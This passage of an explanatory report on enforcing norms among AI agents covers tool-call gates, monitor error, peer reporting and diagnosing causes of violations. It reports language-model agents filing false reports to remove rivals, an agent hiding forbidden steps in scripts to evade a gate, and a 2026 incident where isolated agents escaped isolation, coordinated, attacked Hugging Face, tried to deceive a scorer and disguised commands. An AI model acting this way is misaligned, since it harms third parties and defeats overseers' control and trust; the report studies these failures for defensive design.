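The method turns the search for a norm into a search for a strategy. It adds an agent to the model whose only actions are to issue bans that the other agents must obey. Each norm corresponds to a strategy for this agent, so if the agent has a strategy that makes the objective true, the method can translate that strategy into a norm.

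This takes at most doubly exponential time for an objective like the ambulance's. For one like the road race, it takes at most triply exponential time, or doubly exponential time if the prohibition covers all agents together. The designer can also look for existing norms to remove so that a new objective is met. With ten norms there are 1,024 combinations to try, and checking each one can take doubly exponential time.

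The method needs no information about the agents' goals, because a ban removes the action for every agent, whatever that agent would gain by violating it. This matters in open systems, where different organisations build the agents and may not disclose what they are for. A fine does require such information, because whether 20 units will deter a robot depends on what a minute is worth to its owner. Alechina and colleagues note that their method could easily produce norms with sanctions instead of bans, but achieving the objective would then depend on the agents choosing to avoid the sanctions.

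Like planning, norm synthesis can satisfy an objective as written but not as intended. For example, banning group D from driving at all would also prevent the race. The method does not favour the mildest norm that works, and Alechina and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

### Blocking an agent's tool calls

One current form of regimentation is software that checks a language-model agent's tool calls before they run. Many of these agents use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. Skills often include rules in ordinary language, such as a requirement to confirm before deleting anything, but usually nothing enforces these rules.

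*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates such rules into formal ones. Before each tool call runs, the system checks it against the record of the run so far. If the call would break a rule, the system blocks it and identifies the step at fault.

In the main example, an agent processes video for a self-driving car. One step estimates the camera's own motion, and a later step uses this estimate to find moving objects. The rules require the agent to check the estimate between these steps, but it skips the check. Each call the agent makes is acceptable on its own, so a filter that examines one call at a time would miss the violation.

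On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. A gate with these error rates lets some violations through and stops some agents that are following the rules.

VIGIL can block a forbidden call or one that lacks a required earlier step. If a rule requires a later step, VIGIL can only report at the end of the run that the step never happened. It also records only tool calls, so it cannot check what happens inside a script. An agent that meant to break a rule might hide the forbidden step in a script, so the designer would need other restrictions, such as limits on the files the script can reach.

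### Fines from an unreliable monitor

The basic deterrence condition assumes that only violators pay fines, but real monitors also flag some agents that comply. Suppose a camera fines a robot with probability p if it enters the occupied aisle and with probability q if it stays out, perhaps because the camera sometimes mistakes a passing robot for one driving in.

A robot that enters gains G and pays an average of p × S, where S is the fine. A robot that stays out pays q × S. Staying out is therefore better if:

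(p − q) × S > G

With a gain of 5, a fine of 20 and no false accusations, p had to exceed 25%. If camera errors also lead to fines for 5% of compliant robots, p must exceed 30%. False fines weaken deterrence because a robot that may be fined even if it stays out has less to lose by entering.

A more sensitive camera can therefore deter less. Suppose the camera fines 28% of violators and 1% of compliant robots on its low setting, and 60% and 40% on its high setting. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 27 percentage points on the low setting to 20 on the high one, so entering the aisle adds 5.4 units to the robot's expected fines on the low setting but only 4 on the high one. Since the robot gains 5 units by entering, only the low setting deters it.

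The warehouse can make up for a poor monitor by raising the fine, but compliant robots are sometimes fined too. If p is 20% and q is 5%, the fine must exceed 33.3 units, compared with 25 if there were no false fines. At a fine of 40, a robot that always obeys the rule still loses 2 units per run on average, and its owner may decide to work elsewhere.

The list of fines can also be misleading about how well the system works. Suppose robots break the rule in 10 runs out of 100, and the camera fines 35% of violators and 5% of compliant robots. On average, it issues 3.5 correct fines and 4.5 false ones. The share of false fines rises as deterrence improves, reaching 100% when every robot complies. A supervisor might conclude from the complaints that the camera is useless and remove it, although it may be the only reason the robots stay out of the aisle.

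### Who pays for monitoring

Fines bring in little money to pay for monitoring when deterrence works. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent in an open system may also leave without paying and return under a different identity.

One proposal is for agents to monitor one another in return for scrip, a currency valid only inside the system. Agents also need scrip to use the system's services, and these access fees pay for the monitoring, so the system itself does not bear the cost. An agent that returns under a new name still has to pay the fees.

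The mechanism needs a suitable distribution of tokens among the agents, because an agent with plenty of them has little reason to earn more. Alechina and colleagues proved their results for systems with many agents. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the tokens quickly settled into the needed distribution and stayed close to it.

An earlier version of the work, *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), distinguishes inadvertent violations, which bring the agent no benefit, from strategic ones, which do. Alechina and colleagues show that when perfect enforcement is impossible, the designer can still make the probability of a violation as small as they like.

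The last few violations can be hard to eliminate. Suppose a robot earns 20 tokens for each violation it proves, and each inspection takes effort worth 1 token. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 5% of inspections uncover a violation. If violations become rarer, the robots stop inspecting, and breaking the rule becomes profitable again. The violation rate therefore settles at about 5%. A reward of 200 tokens would lower it to 0.5%, but no reward would lower it to zero. The system could instead pay for every inspection, but robots could then collect the payment without inspecting anything.

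Monitoring is harder still when agents can honestly disagree about whether something is a violation. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) uses Wikipedia as an example, since whether a contribution is acceptable there is often a matter of judgement. There is no official answer to compare reviewers' judgements with, so the paper combines scrip with peer prediction, which rewards reviewers according to how their judgements relate to those of other reviewers.

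### False reports against rivals

Larger rewards for reporting violations also make false reports more tempting. Competing agents may not need a reward, because they benefit when a report removes a rival. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested how language-model agents respond to these incentives in three simulated environments.

| Environment | What the agents do | What they compete for | Source of the norms |
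|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Post advertisements for products | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising rules |
| Chatbots | Answer the same request in pairs | The preference of five simulated users | OpenAI's policies and terms |
| Fishing | Catch up to 100 fish each per round | Fish from a shared lake | A United Nations code for fisheries |

The lake starts with 3,000 fish and can regrow by at most 225 per round, so 20 agents can sustainably catch about 11 each per round. If too few fish remain, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds. The agents can send private messages and report one another for breaking the norms.

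Half of the agents in each simulation were meant to be compliant and half non-compliant. In some simulations, Ye and Steinhardt made the non-compliant agents by further training a base model on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the three environments or with reporting. They made the compliant agents by training the same base model on good advice and secure code. In other simulations, they used prompts. One prompt told the non-compliant agents to win at all costs, a second also hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and a third told them outright to do so by filing reports.

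The first enforcement mechanism was deliberately naive. Any report immediately removed the accused agent, which earned nothing from then on.

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the norms much more often than their counterparts, for example by inventing product claims. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed far more false reports. One agent reported another for selling a competing product and wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Nobody had trained or prompted these agents to misuse reports.

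In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the agents' incentives explain the difference. A marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the rules. Overfishing harms everyone who uses the lake, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offenders.

As a result, the naive mechanism failed in two of the three environments, marketing and chatbots, where it removed compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant ones. It worked better in fishing, but only with the specially trained agents. Agents prompted to win at all costs reported one another so indiscriminately that the fishery simulations ended within three rounds.

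Ye and Steinhardt found a similar pattern with a different base model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing environment, increasing the harmful training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

The instructions in the chatbot experiment may have encouraged misuse of reports by mentioning competition and reporting together. The chatbots rarely filed reports in early trials, so the researchers told them to consider both how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken any norms. Compliant agents received the same instruction, so it does not explain why the others filed more false reports, but an ordinary chatbot without it might misuse reports less often.

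### Reliability scores and escalating penalties

Ye and Steinhardt then tested four mechanisms that check a report before removing anyone. In the simplest, called Checked, a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent if it finds a clear violation. Checked has no penalty for a false report, so the reporter can try again in the next round. A second mechanism, Backfire, therefore removes any reporter whose report the checker rejects. This is risky for honest agents, because both they and the checker sometimes make mistakes.

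The other two mechanisms, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

Score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker has confirmed. In RepVote, the penalty equals the number of rejected reports. In EscRepVote, it grows by 3 for the first rejected report, by 6 for the second and by 9 for the third. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. When agents report the same target, their scores add up, and the mechanism runs a check once the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with a single report, while an agent with a score of 1/3 needs support from other agents or has to report the same target again.

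| Rejected reports | RepVote score | Confirmed reports needed to recover | EscRepVote score | Confirmed reports needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent can keep its score at the starting level by filing two accurate reports for every false one, so 100 of its 300 reports could be false. Under EscRepVote, only nine could be, because each false report takes more accurate reports to offset than the one before.

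Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by the shares of violators and compliant agents that each one removed. They turned these shares into a score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. The table gives the results for agents trained on harmful data and agents explicitly told to misuse reports.

| Mechanism | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, told | Chatbots, told | Fishing, told |
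|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents told to misuse reports, because their many false reports led to their own removal. But it did worse than chance with the trained chatbots. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of non-compliant agent, so it is the safer choice for a platform that does not know what kind of agents it will face. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 combinations, since it often ignored reports from unreliable agents.

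These scores depend on another language model's labels for which agents had actually broken the norms. Ye and Steinhardt compared those labels with a more expensive judge's. If the expensive judge is correct, the cheaper one missed between 20% and 24% of violators and wrongly flagged 3% of compliant agents in marketing, 6% in fishing and 18% in the chatbot environment.

If a platform had the cheaper judge examine every chatbot, p would be about 80% and q about 18%. By the deterrence condition, any fine above 1.6 times the gain from a violation would then be enough. With voluntary reports, p would be lower, because many violations might never reach the judge.

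The experiments measured which agents each mechanism removed, not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents comply, so a mechanism could score well without deterring any agent. Each agent was designed to be either clearly compliant or clearly non-compliant, and none systematically tried to deceive the checker, though Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could.

Removed agents could not return. An agent with three rejected reports has an EscRepVote score of 0.10, but if it could rejoin under a new name, it would start again at 0.67. A platform that cannot verify identities could give newcomers a lower starting score, but honest newcomers would then need support from others before anyone checked the violations they reported.

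## Identifying the cause and choosing the response

When a platform confirms a report and removes an agent, it has established that the agent broke a norm, but not why. The agent may have weighed the norm against a gain, relied on a wrong model, or never learned of the norm. A response that suits one cause can be useless or harmful for another, so the designer has to find out what happened in the run and then look for the cause.

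### Four verdicts on a running trace

A monitor that could only report "satisfied" or "violated" would be of little use during a run, because a robot that has not yet delivered a parcel may still deliver it on time. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use four verdicts that also take the possible continuations of the trace into account:

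- **Permanently satisfied:** the trace so far satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
- **Currently satisfied:** the trace so far satisfies the formula, but some continuation does not.
- **Currently violated:** the trace so far does not satisfy the formula, but some continuation does.
- **Permanently violated:** neither the trace so far nor any continuation satisfies the formula.

Suppose the warehouse robot serves dock B first and the door jams, so that parcel A arrives at minute 12. The monitor gives these verdicts on the three requirements:

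| Minute | Event | Parcel A by minute 10 | Parcel B by minute 12 | Aisle rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robot leaves the depot | Currently violated | Currently violated | Currently satisfied |
| 3 | Parcel B arrives | Currently violated | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| 9 | Robot is late for dock A | Currently violated | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| 11 | Deadline at dock A has passed | Permanently violated | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
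| 12 | Parcel A arrives | Permanently violated | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied |

The aisle rule never becomes permanently satisfied, because the robot could still break it at the next instant. When the run ends, a requirement that is currently satisfied counts as met.

These verdicts depend on how the deadline is written as a formula. A monitor that has only ◇(parcelA ∧ by10) would still report "currently violated" at minute 12, because the formula allows by10, which marks the minutes up to the deadline, to become true again. The table uses by10 U (parcelA ∧ by10), which requires by10 to stay true until the parcel arrives, so no continuation can satisfy it once by10 becomes false without a delivery.

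The monitor also lacks the robot's travel times. As soon as the door jams, the robot can no longer meet the deadline at dock A, but the monitor's verdict does not change until minute 11. If the designer adds the travel times and the length of a jam to the formula, the monitor can raise the alarm when the door jams, and the staff at dock A can prepare for a late parcel.

An example from Winkler and colleagues shows why it helps to look ahead. A number x must rise at every step and equal 2 at some point. If x goes from 0 to 3, a check of the trace so far would show only that x has not been 2 yet. But because x must keep rising, it can never equal 2 later, so the formula is permanently violated.

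### Monitoring with automata and with progression

The usual kind of monitor uses a deterministic automaton, which a program builds from the specification before the run. The program labels each state with a verdict, according to whether accepting and non-accepting states can be reached from it. During the run, the monitor only has to follow the trace from state to state. Building the automaton takes the most computation, as it does in planning with uncertain outcomes.

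Winkler and colleagues propose an alternative based on progression. After each instant, their program rewrites the formula so that it describes only what the rest of the run must satisfy. When parcel B arrives at minute 3, the program removes that parcel's deadline, leaving parcel A's deadline and the aisle rule. The program works out whether the run would satisfy the specification if it ended now, then checks whether any continuation could change that verdict, which is permanent if none could.

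Progression needs no preparation, but each step can double the size of the remaining formula, and checking the possible continuations also takes a lot of computation. Winkler and colleagues therefore also tested a combination that monitors by progression while a second process builds the automaton, then switches to the automaton as soon as it is ready.

One set of tests used rules and traces from the records of real business processes. Each method had 180 seconds to process each of 3,637 formula-trace pairs. The automaton-based monitors finished 72% of the pairs, progression 97% and the combination 98%. When the automaton-based monitors failed, they almost always ran out of time while building the automaton. Across these tests and a second set of formulas from a synthesis competition, progression finished 18% more pairs than the automata, and the combination about 30% more. On pairs that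 both methods finished, the automata were about twice as fast.

Progression had a larger advantage for formulas with arithmetic, such as the one about x, finishing 32 of 36 test cases compared with 19 for the automaton-based method. The problem is undecidable in general for such formulas, meaning no method can decide every case.

An automaton is clearly the better choice for the warehouse robot, because the specification needs only five states and the designer can build the automaton once and use it for every run. Progression suits long specifications that change often, such as a large collection of business rules.

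### Questions that separate the causes

Several different robots could produce the verdicts in the table. One might have a model in which the door always opens. Another might have the correct 10% chance of a jam in its model but accept the risk because the penalty for lateness is low. A third might find the door open and wait in front of it for three minutes to save battery. The monitor would report the same permanent violation for each of them, but three questions can help tell them apart.

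The monitor can be used to determine whether the trace broke the written specification, if the facts it receives are correct. If a faulty sensor reports that an empty aisle is occupied, the monitor will wrongly report a violation by the robot. The designer must also check that the rule applied at the time. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018) point out in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* that an agent can only violate a norm that is in force, so a system needs to record when each norm begins and ends.

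If the trace complies with the specification, the surprise comes from an unexpected plan or a gap in the specification. The supervisor's reaction to an explanation helps to distinguish the trip to dock B from a plan such as switching off the radio.

**Did the world behave as the agent's model allowed?** Shukla, Mohalik and Badrinath (2018), in *Smart Contracts for Multiagent Plan Execution in Untrusted Cyber-physical Systems*, give three conditions for executing a plan properly: the agent starts each action only after completing the actions it depends on, the action's preconditions hold, and its effects hold when it finishes. If the effects do not hold, either the agent did not carry out the action properly or the model's description of the effects is wrong.

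The designer can compare the predicted and observed state after each action. The observations should ideally come from something other than the agent, such as a sensor on the door, because a robot with a faulty position sensor will also record the wrong position. If the model included an unwelcome outcome as a possibility, that outcome is not a modelling error, and the designer should check whether the agent gave the risk the right weight.

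If the planner records the plans it compared, an investigator can check whether the agent knew of a compliant plan and rejected it. Suppose the record for the aisle violation lists a compliant plan that finishes at minute 9, and a violating plan that finishes at minute 8 with an expected fine of 4 units. Then the robot broke the rule for gain. If no compliant plan exists, the requirements conflict. If one exists but the planner ran out of time before finding it, more planning time may help.

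A language-model agent usually has no such list. Its recorded reasoning may mention the alternatives but can be incomplete. The designer can also rerun the agent from the same starting point with one thing changed, such as the size of the fine. This works only if someone saved the agent's model, instructions and penalties at the time, because the agent may have revised them since.

### Faulty agents and dishonest ones

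Some failures look the same whether an agent is broken or dishonest. Shukla and colleagues list four such failures for agents that carry out a joint plan. The examples here are set in the warehouse.

| What the robot does | Possible fault | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Does not carry out its action | Its battery is flat | It saves energy |
| Starts before an earlier step is complete | It received a wrong message | It can begin its next job sooner |
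| Acts although a precondition does not hold | Its sensor is faulty | It benefits if the joint plan fails |
| Reports a delivery that it has not made | Its unloading sensor is stuck | Its owner earns money for each reported delivery |

Shukla and colleagues propose coordinating such plans with smart contracts, programs that run on a ledger shared by all the agents. The contracts obtain data about the devices from an outside service, check the preconditions and effects, and record each step. An agent that violates its contract incurs a penalty. The ledger can show which agent failed to do its part, but not whether the failure was deliberate, so a robot with a stuck sensor incurs the same penalty as one that lies.

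Penalizing the owner can be reasonable if the owner could easily have prevented the fault, for example by charging the battery. A penalty gives owners a reason to maintain their robots, and the warehouse doesn't have to investigate every failure. If the owner could not have prevented or foreseen the fault, the penalty only makes it more expensive to take part.

A pattern over many runs can reveal more than a single failure. Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries, half of them to distant docks, and falsely reports 20 of them as complete. If its sensor gets stuck at random, about 10 of the false reports should concern distant docks. If 19 do, the robot may be avoiding long journeys. But long journeys could also put more strain on the sensor, so the designer should replace the sensor and see whether the pattern continues.

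### How well automated attribution works

Finding the step where a run went wrong takes a lot of work when several agents have produced a long record. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do it. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made its decisive error.

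An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, the decisive error is the earliest one. The experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. They discussed these until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the whole record at once, one step at a time, or in successive halves until one step remained. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On a hand-built team of agents, whose records were often long, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were also too inaccurate for practical use. Newer models may do better, but a designer should measure their accuracy before relying on them.

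Even a correct label would not identify the cause, since an agent can commit a decisive error by accident or on purpose. The definition can also count a sensible risk as an error. If the robot goes to dock B first and the door then jams, replacing that first step with the detour would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues also require the step to be a mistake, but someone who sees only the failed run may not realise that the fast plan was the better choice whenever the lateness penalty was below 85 units.

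### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign a single cause. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve hidden text called a flag. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

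The agents had permission to attack only the software in their tasks, so breaking into another company's systems was a violation. Early reports left open whether they had understood this. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models might not have considered their search for answers cheating. If that were the whole explanation, clearer instructions might have been enough.

The transcripts point to a different explanation. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often described their behaviour as unintended, and found no case where an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Some agents refused to take part. Others raised ethical concerns, but these rarely changed what they did.

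The attack was therefore largely a knowing violation, but it followed failed attempts at the assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an unsolvable task could have stopped and reported the problem, but agents rarely gave up.

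The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Many had already calculated the correct flag, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. The scorer made no such check. They could have received full marks by submitting the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

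Other agents also influenced whether an agent went ahead with an unauthorised action. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. One agent in METR's report acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but gave reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

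The two investigations describe the main motive differently. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident, whereas METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR based part of its analysis on an automated classification of 100 agents' motives, which it did not have time to check carefully. The records were also imperfect, because agents had disguised some commands as others in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks.

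A fine would probably have deterred few of these agents. The deterrence condition from the two previous sections applies only when an agent still has something to lose, and a lower score doesn't deter an agent that expects to fail anyway. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, and one of them reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

OpenAI combined several responses. It is isolating the systems in which agents run their code and extending its monitoring of their recorded reasoning. In training, it rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the software and system prompt of its public product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100.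 This shows that the circumstances affected the behaviour, but not whether the prompt or the software was responsible.

OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, and that the training had reinforced it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures address the root causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to analyse root causes after an incident.

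### Agents that do not know the norm

An agent can break a norm because it does not know the norm exists, even if it has made no false prediction about its actions and rejected no compliant plan. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this ignorance from an unwillingness to comply. An agent enters a simulated community, such as a café, that follows a rule nobody explains. The rule might forbid entering a zone or prescribe the shape of a queue. Li and colleagues made their 50 rules arbitrary so that a model could not know them from its training.

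The agent has 200 steps to work out the rule from other people's behaviour and from the red crosses that mark violations. It then has to complete new tasks without breaking it. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%. Most of its earlier failures therefore happened because it didn't know the rule.

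Agents learn rules slowly from sanctions. Li and colleagues found that the models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents ignore this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but changed its mind only after it was penalized itself. The stronger models' beliefs stopped improving after about 50 steps, although the agents continued to break the rule and see sanctions.

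An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a sanction. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer may join a group's debate only if its messages follow an unstated rule, such as including a particular symbol. If it breaks the rule, the other agents reply "No response." Agents that could only look back at earlier debates largely failed to learn such rules, even with a frontier model. Adding software to work out the rule helped, but the results varied widely.

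Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents harmless habits unrelated to the rule. The newcomers copied these along with the rule, and the ones that followed the rule best copied the most. They continued even when penalized for it. An agent that learns this way may comply and still puzzle its designer, because it also does things that nobody asked for.

These experiments withheld the rule on purpose, but designers usually do not have to withhold it. Akinkunmi and Babalola argue that a report of a violation should identify both the norm and the situation, so that a "sincere agent" can improve. In their example, a supplier must send an order within 48 hours of confirming payment. If the report names this rule as well as the deadline missed on Thursday, the supplier can learn what to do next time, not just what went wrong with one order.

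Running the agent again can show whether ignorance was the cause. Suppose three robots have each entered the occupied aisle, where the gain is 5 units and the fine is 20. One has the wrong timetable and another lacks the rule. Both would expect a 30% chance of detection if they knew they were breaking a rule. The third robot, which expects to escape the fine, puts the chance at 20%.

| Change before the new run | Robot with a wrong timetable | Robot that nobody told about the rule | Robot that expects to escape the fine |
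|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the timetable | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
| State the rule and the fine | Enters | Stays out | Enters |
| Raise the fine to 40 | Enters | Enters | Stays out |

Testing each change on a language-model agent takes many runs, because the agent may behave differently in two runs with identical instructions. New wording can also affect the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the rule.

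### Mixed causes

A designer who changes one thing at a time can miss a combination of causes. Suppose a robot has a wrong timetable and also expects only a 20% chance of detection. If the designer corrects the timetable, the robot knows that it is breaking the rule but enters anyway, because the expected fine is 4 units. If the designer instead raises the fine to 40, the robot still enters, because it believes that the aisle is free. The robot stays out when the designer makes both changes.

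In other cases, either a higher fine or a repair is enough to deter the violation. If the door sometimes jams and a missed deadline costs 50 units, entering the aisle is worth 11.5 units. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected fine is 8, so the robot enters. A fine of 30 would deter it by raising the expected fine to 12. Repairing the door would also deter it, by reducing the gain from entering to 5, and would stop parcels from arriving late.

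### What a wrong response costs

Suppose the warehouse treats late parcels as disobedience and fines the robot for them. The fine would have to reach 85 units to make the detour the better plan. With a fine of 50, the robot is late just as often and loses an average of 5 units per run.

A fine above 85 units changes the plan of a robot that knows about the jams, but the new plan may not be better. If a late parcel does 50 units of harm, the fast plan causes an average of 5 units of harm per run, while the detour adds 8.5 units of time. A fine of 100 would therefore make the warehouse 3.5 units worse off per run. Repairing the door would avoid the harm and save 1.5 units of waiting time, so it is worth up to 6.5 units per run.

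The fine can lead the robot to violate another rule. With a fine of 50 for lateness, a detection rate above 57.5% keeps the robot out of the occupied aisle, where it would endanger people. If the warehouse raises the lateness fine to 100 to make the robot punctual, the robot's best compliant plan is the detour, and entering the aisle instead saves it 15 units. This gives the robot a stronger reason to enter, so the detection rate must exceed 75% to keep it out.

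The opposite mistake is to treat a deliberate violation as a planning error and give the agent a more accurate model. Suppose the camera in the aisle works in half of all runs and detects 60% of violations when it does. A robot whose model includes only the average detection rate of 30% calculates an expected fine of 6 units and stays out. If the designer adds the camera's schedule to the robot's model, it enters whenever the camera is off. The robot now predicts detection more accurately but breaks the rule in half of its runs instead of none.

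Punishing accidents is especially costly when competitors enforce a rule by retaliating. In the earlier example of two delivery firms, each earns 15 per round if both comply, and a firm that violates alone earns 20 while the other earns 8. Suppose one firm's robot enters the aisle because of a wrong timetable. If each firm responds to a violation by breaking the rule forever, both soon earn only 13 per round. If each firm copies the other's last move (tit for tat), they take turns violating and average 14.

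Wu and Axelrod studied such accidents in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). They found that a generous version of tit for tat, which sometimes leaves a violation unpunished, is very effective against players that have not adapted to errors. When the other players have adapted, a contrite version does even better. A contrite player that has violated by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn. If the firms in the example were contrite, they would return to compliance after one round of retaliation, and each would have lost only 2 units in total.

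With contrition, the injured firm does not have to find out whether the violation was an accident, but the firm that made the mistake has to recognise it and is still punished for it. Generosity requires neither firm to identify the cause, but it also benefits a firm that violates on purpose.

Government inspectors face a similar problem with companies. In 1984, Kagan and Scholz described three reasons why companies break regulations, each of which calls for a different kind of inspector. Some companies calculate that a violation is profitable, and need an inspector who acts like a police officer. Some disagree with a rule on principle, so the inspector has to persuade them or adapt the rule. Others are badly organised and need an inspector who advises them like a consultant, because a larger fine won't make them more competent. These companies resemble agents whose plans fail or that don't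 know the norm.

### Matching the response to the cause

When people are in danger, the designer should act before diagnosing the cause. Closing a gate or pausing the agent prevents further harm whatever the cause. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing also preserves records that the agent or its designer might otherwise change. Once the situation is safe, the designer can choose a more specific response.

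| Cause | Evidence | Fitting response | Effect of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but unexpected plan | The trace complies, and the supervisor accepts the plan once it is explained | Explain the plan | A penalty makes the robot choose a familiar but slower plan |
| Gap in the specification | The trace complies, but the supervisor rejects the plan even after an explanation | Repair the specification | A fine for one trick leaves the others open |
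| Conflicting requirements | No compliant plan exists | Set priorities, or let the agent ask | Higher fines only change which rule the agent breaks |
| Plan failure | An action had an outcome that the model excluded or treated as unlikely | Correct the model, add slack or a contingent policy, or repair the equipment | Fines cost the agent money without changing its plan, or make another violation more attractive |
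| Ignorance of the norm | Nobody told the agent the norm, and it complies once it knows | State the norm, and name it in every violation report | Unexplained sanctions teach slowly and may lead the agent to copy irrelevant habits |
| Violation for gain | The agent rejected a compliant plan, and a higher expected fine changes its choice | Use a gate, or an expected sanction larger than the gain | A better model helps the agent to avoid detection |
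| Justified exception | Independent evidence shows that compliance would have done more harm | Waive the sanction and consider changing the norm | A heavy sanction may make the agent comply in the next emergency |
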